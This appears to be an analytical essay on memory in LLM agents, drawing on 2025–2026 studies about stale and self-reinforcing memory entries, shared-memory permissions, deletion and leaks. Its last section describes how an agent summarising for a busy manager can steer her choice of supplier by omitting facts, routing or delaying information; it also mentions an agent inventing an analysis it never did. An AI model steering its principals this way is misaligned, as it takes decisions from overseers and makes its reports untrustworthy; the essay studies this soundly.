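Mistaken entries in an agent's memory are harder to correct when they are unfavourable. If agent A wrongly records a supplier as reliable, the firm keeps ordering and soon finds out. If A wrongly records one as unreliable, the firm stops ordering and gets no new deliveries that could correct the entry. Suppose four good suppliers each deliver late one time in ten, and A drops any supplier whose first delivery is late. The chance that A drops at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

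A's own research may not correct the mistake either. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies confirmation bias in how models choose what evidence to test, rather than in how they interpret evidence they already have. An agent with this bias might search for complaints about X and never look for satisfied customers.

Wrong entries can also multiply. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that retrieves a faulty record as an example, imitates it and stores the result, which can then become an example for later tasks. In the paper's driving tests, agents performed worse with memories containing such errors than with error-free versions of the same memories.

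*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) suggests that an error can return even after someone deletes the original entry. A stored rule influences what the agent does, the agent's log records those actions, and a later session may infer the same rule from the log. For example, if the firm deleted "X is unreliable", A's records would still contain several shortlists without X, and a later session could conclude from them that X is unsuitable.

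Their remedy is to keep the logs but not the rules. For each task, the agent can derive new advice from relevant logs and throw it away afterwards. The researchers tested this with three openly available models on household tasks, online shopping and science exercises, over ten rounds of learning. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents using this method succeeded in 59.9% of new tasks. Agents that stored only logs succeeded in 53.5%, those that stored only rules in 49.0%, and those that stored both in 49.3%.

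A more direct comparison used the same method but either stored or discarded the advice:

| Model and task | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is good evidence that stored advice can do harm, but weaker evidence that errors reproduce in the way the researchers propose. In most of six settings, rules descended from one that looked harmful were more likely to look harmful themselves. However, the researchers judged harm by whether tasks that used a rule failed more often, and those tasks may have been harder. In a separate test on 30 tasks, an agent succeeded in 40% with correct skills, 23% with none and 20% with wrong ones. The agent therefore completed only about one fewer task with wrong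 skills than with none, and the test did not check whether wrong skills led to new wrong ones.

An agent's own grades or a user's silence can also make an error look confirmed. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that grade their past work and use the grades to choose which memories to reuse. A could give its shortlist a high grade although nobody had compared X with the suppliers on it. In the simulated conversations of *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), agents treated remembered details as given, and wrong details became entrenched when users confirmed them or let them pass. If A writes "since X is unreliable, I have left it out" and the manager doesn't object, A may take that as agreement in later sessions.

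### Revising: noticing that an entry no longer holds

A can correct its entry only if it notices that something has changed, and often nobody will tell it directly. For example, X might announce a new warehouse near the firm without mentioning its earlier delay.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models draw such conclusions. They built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without openly contradicting it, and placed them in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one example, a user cycles to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. Each scenario came with three requests:

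- **A direct question:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **A false premise:** Since the user rides every day, can you write a bicycle maintenance plan?
- **An ordinary request:** Can you suggest how I should commute this week?

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for scenarios where both remarks concern the same thing, such as the city where the user lives. The second is for scenarios with knock-on effects, as with the broken leg.

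| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary models, usually accepted a false premise that it could identify as outdated when asked directly. If the manager asks "Is X still unreliable?", A is therefore more likely to check the old entry than if the manager asks "Since X is unreliable, whom else should we ask?", which makes A more likely to build on it.

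Poor retrieval explained only some of the failures. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, found the new evidence for 77.5% of the false-premise requests but still gave a wrong answer in 99% of those cases. It had also missed earlier chances to correct its store. When new evidence arrived, it found the corresponding old entry in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update.

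The prototype CUPMem compares old entries with new evidence as it arrives. A language model decides whether to keep each old entry, retire it, replace it or mark the current situation as unknown. The search includes related topics, so news of a broken leg can retire an entry about cycling. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though the prototype still failed most of the ordinary requests. The same researchers designed both the prototype and the test. The newest model they tested dates from March 2026, so later models may do better without a system like CUPMem.

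### Why restoring the instructions may not restore the behaviour

Suppose the firm had told A to reject suppliers quickly and then restored its original, more cautious instructions. A's memory would still contain verdicts it reached under the instruction to reject quickly. Unlike persona drift within a session, those verdicts would survive a restart.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, describes an agent as having five layers that can change: its original training, later training in how to behave, its self-description, its memory, and any changes to its weights during use. The layers differ in how hard they are to oversee, which Tallam expresses as

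difficulty = m × c × (1 − r) / (o + 0.05),

where m is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe it. Tallam's illustrative values give the self-description a difficulty of only 0.02, because anyone can read it and restore an old version. Memory scores 0.61. People can read it too, but they cannot easily tell how an entry will affect decisions. These values are Tallam's estimates, not measurements.

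The framework predicts a ratchet, in which the longer a change stays in place, the more it influences other layers and the less people achieve by reversing only the original change. Tallam tested this with a gpt-4.1-mini agent whose self-description included instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam edited the description so that the instructions were to be concise and decisive. While this version was active, users repeatedly asked for quick answers with few caveats, and the agent could store these preferences. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the memory.

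A judge model scored answers to five difficult tasks, such as whether to approve a contract with a vague clause, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Self-description | Memory from the decisive period | Decisive style | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | No | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | No | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Yes | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored | Yes | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the decisiveness score by 5.0 points, and 3.4 of those points remained after the restoration. Tallam's measure of how much of the change persisted is therefore 3.4/5.0 = 0.68.

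The experiment shows that memory can outweigh a visible self-description, but not that the edited description caused the lasting change. The memory contained real requests from users, such as "speed and momentum matter more than completeness", and an agent that had been careful throughout might have stored and followed the same requests. Testing that would require a fifth condition, in which the agent had the careful description while it collected its memories. The experiment also used only one small model and five tasks.

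### Can memory change without changing the agent?

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* that an agent can consolidate its memories without any change to its identity. Their example is a robot that an auditor has certified. The robot's identity is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file called the manifest. Changing the manifest would change the hash and could require a new certificate.

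Their system keeps an append-only log of events and derives facts from it by fixed rules. For instance, if a robot fails three times to lift a glass cup with 15 newtons of force and succeeds twelve times with 25, the system stores a recommendation of 25 newtons, a confidence of 0.83, the number of observations and a link to the events. It keeps these facts outside the manifest, so adding or changing them cannot alter the hash.

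This proves that the certificate stays the same, but the robot's behaviour still changes, by design, because the software that plans its actions reads the new facts. In a simulation of 1,000 decisions, the system made 79.8% fewer unproductive attempts than a comparison method.

Qin and colleagues define identity by a certificate, while Tallam measures behaviour, so their accounts do not contradict each other. If A had such a certificate, the certificate would be the same before and after A wrote off supplier X, and an auditor who checked only the certificate would not notice the change.

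The links to the original events are more useful for finding errors. An entry that reads "late deliveries: 1 of 1", with a link to X's email, would show that the verdict rests on a single delivery. If the firm later required at least five deliveries before judging a supplier, the software could apply the new rule to the same log and remove the verdict. If a language model had written the summary, rerunning the model would not reliably correct it, because the model may summarise the same events differently each time.

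### Keeping everything or forgetting

Stored advice and outdated facts both made agents perform worse in the experiments, which is a good reason to forget them. A larger store also takes more resources to keep and search. Privacy is another reason to forget. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, using memory improved an agent's responses but also revealed more about the user, and the difference grew with each session. Even an idealised filter on what users said reduced the leak only by removing the improvement in responses.

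Forgetting has its own dangers. If A deletes the note about the road closure but keeps "X is unreliable", its memory is worse than if it had deleted both. An agent that forgets its failures may also repeat them. Wang and colleagues' method uses records of failed attempts to warn the agent about similar mistakes. If software wrongly merges two suppliers and overwrites one, no one can recover the lost entry. Murshed also describes a method that marks the old version as invalid but keeps it, so people can undo a wrong merge.

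Sometimes an agent can safely forget everything. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), an interview study of 16 practitioners, describes a coding agent that behaved strangely after its memory became corrupted. Clearing the memory and reloading the code solved the problem. As with handovers, A would lose more if its memory were cleared, because it can't repeat its calls and deliveries. Such repairs may also depend on luck, since practitioners reported that nobody in their organisations was responsible for agent memory, although only three discussed the subject in depth.

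The best-supported compromise is to keep observations longer than the conclusions drawn from them. But logs can contain errors too, and the agents in those experiments learned right away whether they had succeeded, which A rarely does. For supplier X, the firm could keep the delivery date, the length of the delay and X's explanation, and let the verdict expire after a month. X would then return to the shortlist, and a second trial delivery would provide the evidence that the old entry had kept the firm from collecting. The firm could delete the driver's name and phone number straight away, since they have no bearing on whether X delivers on time.

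## Who may read, write and delete shared memory

A driver's phone number is easy to delete from agent A's notes, but A shares the file with agents B and C and the manager, and B may already have copied the number into its plan for the next delivery. When several agents and people use one store, the firm has to decide whose entries count, who may see them and what happens to any copies.

### Problems that a private notebook doesn't have

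Agents can overwrite each other's work. Suppose B and C open the notes file at the same time. B adds the agreed price and saves the file. C then adds a payment and saves its own version, which erases the price. Software can prevent this by refusing to save a file that has changed since the agent opened it, but it can't determine this way which of two contradictory entries is right. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) lists simultaneous writes as one of two main challenges for multi-agent memory. According to *AIM* (2026), no existing benchmark tests whether a store stays correct when agents write to it simultaneously.

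Agents can also read an entry for a purpose other than the one it was recorded for. The manager records the $40,000 limit so that B can negotiate. If an agent that answers suppliers' questions searches the same store, a question about price may well bring up the limit. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with simulated users in which a search across a common pool returned other users' entries. Each of three measures blocked these leaks: dividing the store by user, filtering by owner, and checking ownership before the model received the results.

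Recording an entry's owner restricts access only if the software checks the owner every time it reads the store. *Cross-agent memory sharing*, part of the documentation from the database company Neo4j, warns that not every memory operation enforces the user identifier. One message search accepts a session number but doesn't limit its results to that session.

Finally, copies of a record can remain after the record is deleted. Ding and colleagues list several conditions that a persistent system should meet, one of which is that deletions spread to derived records. They reviewed 435 works and found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it or giving it up.

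### Four separate rights

Many frameworks either share all memory or give each agent a store that no other agent can open. A finer scheme separates four rights: to read an entry, to propose one, to make it binding for everyone, and to correct or delete it. For the supplier contract, the firm might assign them as follows:

| | Read | Propose | Make binding | Correct or delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
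| Agent A | Supplier research | Findings about suppliers | No | Its own unapproved findings |
| Agent B | Research, negotiations, spending limit | Terms and next steps | No | Its own unapproved proposals |
| Agent C | Approved terms, spending limit, payments | Payments it has made | No | Nothing, but it can add a correction |
| Manager | Everything about the contract | Anything | Yes | Any entry about the contract |
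| Employee who adds a private note | The note and its copies | The note | No | The note and its copies |

If A could make its own entries binding, B and C would have to follow its verdict on supplier X after one late delivery. If C could delete payment entries, it could remove the evidence that it had paid twice.

Existing designs often combine these rights. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) gives owners full control and lets stewards edit shared work and task specifications. Viewers can ask questions and add their own data but cannot change the original. A steward's right to edit therefore covers adding material and correcting what others wrote.

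Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, a preliminary IBM report, that a memory store may contain entries from an agent, its user, other agents and the organisation. Storing them all does not determine which takes precedence. They want the software between agents and storage to decide whether to add each new entry, merge it with an existing one, let it replace an old one, quarantine it or reject it.

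### Reading when permissions change

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for who may read memory entries. The system records which users may use which agents, and which agents may use which resources, such as databases and tools. Each memory entry is either private to one user or shared, and has a permanent label listing the time, the contributing user, the agents involved and the resources they used.

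Suppose agent a is working for user u at time t. It may read an entry m only if both conditions hold:

- agents(m) ⊆ agents that u may use at time t
- resources(m) ⊆ resources that a may use at time t

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. For example, C uses the bank's records to write in shared memory that the firm can't pay a deposit before the tenth. The manager, who may use all three agents, then asks B for a draft offer. The first condition holds because the manager may use C, but the second fails because B has no access to the bank's records, so B can't read the entry. A trainee who may use only A and B couldn't read it through any agent.

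Job roles determine what goes on the lists. In one simulated company, a strategy director could consult all four agents, while a market researcher, a financial analyst and a logistics lead could each consult only some. The software applies current permissions at every read, so a user who loses access to an agent also loses access to old entries made with it. Separate rules for writing can remove names or block sensitive content before an entry is shared.

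When half of the questions overlapped between five simulated users, full sharing of saved work reduced calls to outside resources by up to 61%, and average accuracy stayed above 90%. In another test, the researchers granted permissions step by step and then withdrew them. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use. The researchers acknowledge that they have not studied large companies where many users write at once, and that language models may still breach a policy.

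The label on each entry can be incomplete because it lists only the resources that agents used while creating that entry. If an agent summarises C's note without opening the bank's records, the summary's label will omit those records unless the software copies them from the note's label. That omission could let B use the summary to read information that it was not allowed to read in the note.

### Leaks and contradictions in a live service

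*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways shared memory fails and a mechanism to prevent each one. The researchers tested the mechanisms on MemClaw, a commercial memory service they built.

| Failure | Mechanism | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads an entry that is not meant for it | Every entry has a scope: one agent, a team, the whole company or a restricted group | One agent could read another team's entry; after a repair, none of 36 such attempts succeeded |
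| Agents work from outdated information | The service passes new entries on to the rest of the team | Team members found the new entry in 117 of 120 checks |
| Contradictory entries both stay active | The newer entry marks the older one as outdated | Correct in all 90 cases where the service had accepted both |
| Nobody can tell where an entry came from | Each entry stores its writer and the entry it builds on | The test software traced all 50 chains of four entries back to their start |

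The leak happened because the service filtered entries by team, though imperfectly, when an agent searched, but not when an agent requested an entry by its number. For those requests, the service correctly identified the agent and then checked only which company it belonged to. An agent that had picked up the number of another team's entry could therefore open it.

Searches also returned entries that the searching agent was not supposed to see, in 72 of 164 attempts. Those searches used a key with access to the whole company's data, which may explain some of the results. In a separate test of new entries, none leaked to other teams in 80 attempts.

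In the contradiction test, two safeguards conflicted. If the manager raises the spending limit from $40,000 to $45,000, the two entries differ in only one number, so the service may reject the second as a near-duplicate. MemClaw looked for duplicates before saving an entry and for contradictions only afterwards, so it never checked the rejected entries for contradictions. It rejected 206 of 400 entries in this test, partly because the test sentences were too similar. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions first.

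Even a system that detects every contradiction needs more than the time of writing to decide which entry applies. If the newest entry always applied, B could replace the manager's limit by writing a higher one later.

### Making an entry binding

Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ask who decides that a proposed entry becomes part of the institution's shared memory. They distinguish four approaches:

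- **No review:** Whatever an agent writes remains.
- **Written principles:** People write the principles and software applies them.
- **Tests or metrics:** Software keeps the entries that score well.
- **Ratification:** A person or committee approves each entry.

They do not rank these approaches. Tests work well for things software can measure, such as whether a procedure runs faster. Ratification suits matters of judgement, but it is slow and depends on a reviewer who understands the subject.

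To limit the number of approvals, Cuadros and colleagues divide memory into four layers: each agent's own memory, the shared institutional memory, an archive, and the current state of projects. Only the shared institutional memory needs full ratification. B could update the state of the negotiations freely, but a rule such as "set-up fees always need approval" would have to go through these steps:

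1. An agent or person drafts the entry and attaches evidence.
2. A reviewer compares it with the evidence and with how the system currently behaves.
3. A named authority ratifies it, rejects it or abstains.
4. If the authority ratifies it, the software stores it along with its author, evidence, ratifier and any version it replaces.

Rejected, abstained and replaced entries can all still be inspected. If A proposes "Supplier X is unreliable" and the manager rejects it because it rests on one delivery, the record keeps both the proposal and the decision. A later session with the same idea can then see that the manager has already considered it.

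This preserves a disagreement between a proposer and a ratifier, but it doesn't resolve one between ratifiers. Cuadros and colleagues call for a final arbiter and leave open how several ratifiers should share authority. Until someone decides, the firm could mark an entry as disputed and show both views, so that agents don't treat either as settled. (A ratifier also gains influence over later decisions, which is a separate problem.)

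The evidence comes from one running system, which in April 2026 had 12 records of events, 10 of them ratified, and eight principles, all ratified by the same operator. Before the ratification procedure existed, three false entries stayed in one memory file until an audit. Afterwards, an agent still invented an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator recorded the failure and ratified a principle that agents should abstain in such cases. Without a comparison system, nobody can tell whether ratification reduced errors overall.

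### When an evaluator's taste enters the memory

An agent's stored histories can influence other agents without anyone approving them. If a program grades past work and stores the highest-scoring examples, the way it grades helps determine what later agents imitate.

*Memory Contagion* (Zewen Liu, 2026) tested this with an evaluator biased toward long answers. An agent wrote four answers to each question, and the evaluator picked one to store. A second agent then answered questions with access to either this memory or one selected by an unbiased evaluator. Liu measured how far the scores of the two sets of answers differed, with zero meaning no influence.

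On an older DeepSeek model, the difference was 13.18, with a 95% interval from 9.05 to 21.10. The selection had raised the average length of the stored answers only from 290 words to 298. When a model summarised the answers before storing them, the difference fell to 2.03, probably because summarising shortens long texts. Some influence was measurable when just a fifth of the stored answers came from the biased evaluator.

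Two newer models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no such effect, though Liu tested the Claude model only once. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not carry over in any of 15 controlled runs. The finding therefore covers only one bias in one older model. The firm still has reason to record who or what graded each example, because a reviewer who sees only well-written answers can't tell that the grader filtered out the short ones.

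### Useful, discreet and able to forget

*GATEMEM* (2026) tests whether agents respect access rights in practice. Its researchers wrote 91 long episodes set in hospitals, offices, education and households, with an average of 13 people and 223 turns each. During an episode, people add facts, change them, change who may see them and ask the agent to forget some. The agent knows who is asking and what the access rules are, but it doesn't know what a question is testing. The 2,218 questions cover three abilities:

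- **Usefulness (U):** the share of authorised requests that the agent answers correctly and completely.
- **Access violations (A):** the share of unauthorised requests where the agent reveals protected information or fails to refuse or redact.
- **Forgetting failures (F):** the share of questions about deleted information where the agent reveals it or fails to respond that it has no such memory.

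The overall score is U × (1 − A) × (1 − F), so an agent can't make up for leaks by being helpful. With the full history of a hospital episode in its context, GPT-5.4 scored 0.914 × 0.896 × 0.977 = 0.80.

| Model and method | Setting | Usefulness | Access violations | Forgetting failures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full history | Hospital | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4, search with access rules | Hospital | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 31.8% |
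| GPT-5.4, mem0 | Hospital | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.6% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | Office | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, search with access rules | Office | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, full history | Office | 90.3% | 19.3% | 6.8% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, full history | Office | 88.3% | 69.0% | 64.9% | 9.6% |

Giving the model the full history produced the best overall score in most comparisons, but GPT-5.4 still failed about a third of the access tests in the office setting. The full history includes confidential and deleted text, and only the model's judgement keeps that text out of the answer. Adding information about the requester and the access rules to an ordinary search reduced GPT-5.4's violations from 29.8% to 19.9% in the office setting and from 25.0% to 10.9% in the hospital setting, but in the hospital setting GPT-5.4's usefulness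 also fell, from 64.8% to 37.1%.

The failure rates count responses of the wrong type as well as disclosures. Some disclosures were subtle. When a relative asked whether a patient's chart came from dermatology or concerned a sexually transmitted infection, one memory system labelled its answer as redacted but confirmed that it was the infection chart. Agents also revealed deleted information when someone asked them to confirm it with a yes or no.

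The researchers used another model to grade the answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with it on at least 97.7% of labels. The newest models may do better than those tested. Even so, a model that usually withholds forbidden entries is a weak safeguard, and *Who Remembers What?* (2026) warns that a low leak rate in a test does not justify sharing memory without access control. The firm should filter out forbidden entries before they reach the model and rely on the model to withhold them only as a second safeguard.

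### Withdrawing a note that eight agents have read

Suppose an employee in purchasing writes in the shared memory that she will be on medical leave from March and asks the agents to finish the contract before then. Eight agents read the note. Three of them write summaries:

- The calendar agent writes: "On medical leave from March."
- B writes: "Our contact is away from March, so finish negotiations in February."
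- A planning agent writes: "Contract deadline: 28 February."

Two days later, the employee withdraws the note. To delete it, the firm has to deal with every place where its content may remain:

| Place | What deletion requires |
|---|---|
| The original entry | Remove it from the store, search index, caches, old versions and backups |
| The three summaries | Find them, then delete or rewrite them |
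| Sessions still running | Restart them from a context without the note |
| Compacted histories | Discard any that may contain the note, including encrypted ones that nobody can read |
| Logs of what each model received | Erase the text but keep the time and entry number |
| Messages already sent | Ask the recipients to delete them |

*Finding the summaries* requires links from the original note to everything derived from it. MemClaw's links lead from a newer entry back to an older one, so the firm would have to search for every entry that names the note as its source, then for every entry based on those. In Margalit and colleagues' tests, the test software filled in these links, but agents that write freely may not. The five agents that read the note without summarising it leave no link, so the firm needs a log of who read each entry as well as who wrote it.

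Deciding what to do with the summaries takes judgement. The calendar agent's entry contains the secret and must be deleted. B's entry no longer mentions illness but still reveals the absence, so someone should rewrite it without that reason. The deadline by itself discloses little, and the project may depend on it. If the manager still wants the deadline, the firm can keep it and record that the manager set it. Deleting the original reason means a later reviewer can't check it.

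Keeping only a trace of a deleted entry conflicts with the approach of Cuadros and colleagues, who replace entries without erasing them. Their approach suits a mistaken verdict on supplier X, because others can learn from the mistake. But keeping the old text of a medical note readable would defeat the purpose of deleting it. The firm can erase the content and keep the entry's number, the time of deletion and the name of the person who deleted it. This helps the software block an old copy with the same number, but not a paraphrase that an agent saves as a new entry.

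*Checking the result* is also difficult. The firm can ask the agents direct, indirect and yes-or-no questions about the leave, as *GATEMEM* does. But *GATEMEM* tests only what agents reveal, and states that it cannot certify erasure from databases, indexes, caches or summaries. Suppose the note exists in 12 places (the original, three summaries and eight logs) and each erasure has an independent 98% chance of success. The chance that at least one copy remains is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%.

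Restricting the note at the start would have been easier. Only the manager needed to know about the leave, and the agents needed only the deadline.

### Is shared memory a commons?

A commons is a resource that many people use and no single user controls. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) identifies eight conditions that long-lasting, community-managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems tended to share. Cuadros and colleagues argue that shared memory resembles a commons because it also needs boundaries, monitoring, ways to settle conflicts and ways to correct errors.

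| Ostrom's condition | In shared memory | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Scopes and permissions | Well, until someone copies an entry |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Stricter approval for binding rules than for project notes | Well |
| Users can help change the rules | Employees take part in setting them | Possible, but one operator ratified everything in the system described above |
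| Monitoring | Logs of reads and writes | Well, though logs can themselves contain confidential text |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning to the agent's owner, then limits on what the agent may write | Partly, because a fine means little to most agents |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A named arbiter | Well, if the firm appoints one |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | The employer or vendor accepts the users' rules | Doubtful where either owns the store |
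| Smaller groups within larger ones | Team rules within company rules | Well |

Cuadros and colleagues list graduated requirements for ratification among the commons principles in their design. But Ostrom's condition is that penalties increase with repeated or serious violations, and stricter approval of entries does not replace such penalties.

Information also differs from grass in that reading it doesn't use it up. B can read the spending limit and leave it available to other agents, so scarcity is no reason to ration reading. The case for restricting it is that disclosure can do harm, and excluding a reader later doesn't undo that harm. Grass can grow back once a herder is kept off the pasture, but an agent that loses access to a note may keep a copy, and any secret it has read stays disclosed.

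Agents that share memory can overuse the space in each other's contexts. In an example from Jayaram and colleagues, a shared index holds a programmer's instruction to use Java 11. After a week of long tool logs, searches return the logs instead of the instruction, although nobody has deleted it. Each agent benefits from storing its own logs, but all of them are worse off when searches return mostly clutter. This resembles overgrazing of a shared pasture, and commons rules such as limits on what each agent may add are a reasonable response.

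The comparison works well for rules about which entries are binding and how much each agent may store, since these affect every user of the memory, but not for confidential notes. If users voted on whether to keep the employee's note, those who found it useful for planning could outvote her. *Who Remembers What?* calls for consent before a system shares someone's experience, and for a way to inspect and delete what it has learned from them. The firm can let its staff decide together how agents use the spending limit, but the employee should be able to withdraw her medical note without anyone else's approval.

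## How control of shared context gives power over decisions

Access rules determine which entries the manager may open, but she has time to read only a few of them. When she chooses a supplier, she relies mostly on a note agent A wrote for her. A's note can therefore change her choice, even though A has no right to choose the supplier. A person who ratifies entries in shared memory has similar influence because later sessions start from those entries.

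The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A decider, whether a person or an agent, acts on the context it receives.
2. The decider cannot cheaply check what someone has left out of that context.
3. Whoever selects, summarises, routes or delays the context can therefore change the decision without having the right to make it.

A *selects* when it quotes three of supplier X's references and omits the fourth. It *summarises* when it shortens "one delivery, three days late because of a road closure" to "one late delivery". It *routes* when it sends X's improved offer to agent B instead of the manager, and it *delays* when it gets the offer to her the day after she has signed. None of this requires a false statement or a plan to mislead. In the same way, the orchestrators that failed to pass on the name of a data field changed what their sub-agents built.

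### Four facts out of ten

Suppose A has found ten equally important facts that bear on the choice between X and another bidder, Y. Six favour X and four favour Y, so the manager would choose X if she read them all. But the note has room for only four facts, and she picks whichever supplier has more of them in its favour.

There are 210 ways to choose four facts from ten:

| Facts for X | Facts for Y | Number of possible notes | Supplier the note favours |
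|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 15 | X |
| 3 | 1 | 20 × 4 = 80 | X |
| 2 | 2 | 15 × 6 = 90 | Neither |
| 1 | 3 | 6 × 4 = 24 | Y |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | Y |

There are 95 notes that favour X, 90 that are tied and 25 that favour Y. If A picked its four facts at random, the note would favour Y about 12% of the time. If A's instructions or an old memory entry lead it to favour Y, it can write such a note every time using only true facts. Of the 25 notes that favour Y, 24 include one fact for X, which makes them look balanced and so more persuasive than the one that includes none.

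Ties can also produce the same result. If Y is the current supplier and the firm stays with it whenever there is a tie, then 115 of the 210 notes, more than half, lead to Y. Whoever sets that default therefore has influence too.

Making the note longer limits A's power less than one might expect. With room for seven facts, A can include all four for Y and only three for X. With eight, the best A can do for Y is a tie, and with nine or more, every possible note favours X. A's power depends much more on how close the decision is. If seven facts supported X and three supported Y, only 7 of the 210 possible four-fact notes would favour Y, and if the split were eight to two, none would.

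In practice, some facts matter more than others, which can make it easier for a curator to steer a decision. If one fact outweighs the rest, such as a supplier's pending bankruptcy, the curator only has to omit that one.

### Three objections

Context doesn't determine everything, because deciders also know things that nobody has put in front of them. The manager remembers earlier suppliers, and a model has its training and often a search tool. But the first premise doesn't require context to determine everything. A model may learn sound general principles from training, but it can't learn from training whether supplier X delivered on time in March. For facts about the case at hand, it depends on its context, including the results of its own searches. It will also search only if something in the context suggests that a search is worthwhile.

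A complete log only partly weakens the second premise. The manager can easily trace each fact in the note to its source, but to find an omitted fact, she has to read the whole record or already suspect what is missing. If she had time to read the whole record, she wouldn't need the note. A model can read the record faster than she can, but the takeover tests with the full history showed that access alone isn't enough for a model either.

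A wary manager might also count omissions against Y, reasoning that A would have mentioned more points for Y if it had them. But to infer this, she would need to know which way A leans and how many facts it had to choose from. When the note has room for only four facts, she expects most facts to be left out anyway.

The manager can limit A's influence by rejecting the note, changing A's instructions or replacing A. But to use these powers well she needs a reason, and she will not find one in the note. If she rejected notes at random, she would lose the benefit of A's research. The threat of replacement works only if someone eventually discovers what A left out. This tends to be hard when the decision is a choice between suppliers, because once the firm has signed with Y, nobody sees how X would have performed.

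### Who decides when the supervisor is busy

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. They attribute the difference to who has the relevant information.

In their model, a supervisor and an agent consider several projects and carry out at most one. At first, all the projects look alike to both of them, and some would do serious harm. Each then investigates and learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The supervisor succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. More effort raises these probabilities but is more burdensome.

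An informed supervisor picks the project she likes best. If only the agent is informed, it proposes its own favourite, and she approves it. Approval is sensible on her part, since a project that she picked blindly might be one of the harmful ones, while the agent's favourite is usually worth something to her too. The agent's proposal therefore decides the matter with probability (1 − E)e. For an agent with e = 0.9, the possibilities are:

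| Who is informed | What happens | Probability | If E = 0.2 | If E = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor | She picks her favourite project | E | 20% | 5% |
| Only the agent | She approves the agent's proposal | (1 − E)e | 72% | 85.5% |
| Neither | No project goes ahead | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 8% | 9.5% |

The supervisor has the same formal authority in both columns, but when she investigates less, she makes the choice herself in only a quarter as many cases.

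How much this costs her depends on how far the agent's aims match hers. Suppose her favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth αB on average, with α between 0 and 1. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Lowering E from 0.2 to 0.05 reduces this from 0.56B to 0.48B if α is 0.5, but only from 0.85B to 0.82B if α is 0.9. A supervisor who trusts a well-informed agent can therefore reasonably check less. In the model, she also gains from checking less because an agent that expects fewer reversals works harder. Aghion and Tirole were writing about employees, and it is much less clear that a language model would work harder for this reason.

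Aghion and Tirole's account of what weakens a supervisor's control fits the supplier contract better. An overloaded supervisor has little time for each matter and endorses proposals she would otherwise reject. Urgency has the same effect. They mention company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept a document if they get involved only after receiving it. A lowers E without hiding anything if it delivers its note an hour before the deadline.

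The model also predicts when an agent will help its supervisor investigate. If the agent shares information that makes her own inquiries easier, she is more likely to be informed and to choose for herself. Let β be the share of its full benefit that the agent gets when she chooses. The agent gains from sharing only if β is greater than e. If e = 0.9, for example, her choice must give the agent more than 90% of the benefit it would get from its own favourite option. The better informed the agent already is, the less it gains from a well-informed supervisor.

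E stands for the supervisor's own investigation, so if the manager reads only A's summary, E is zero for everything A omitted. A's proposal then decides the outcome whenever A is informed, which is 90% of the time. The manager's position is worse than the model suggests, because the supervisor in the model knows when she has learned nothing, whereas a manager who has read four clear facts may believe she is informed. Verifying the facts doesn't solve this, since she can confirm all four and still choose Y.

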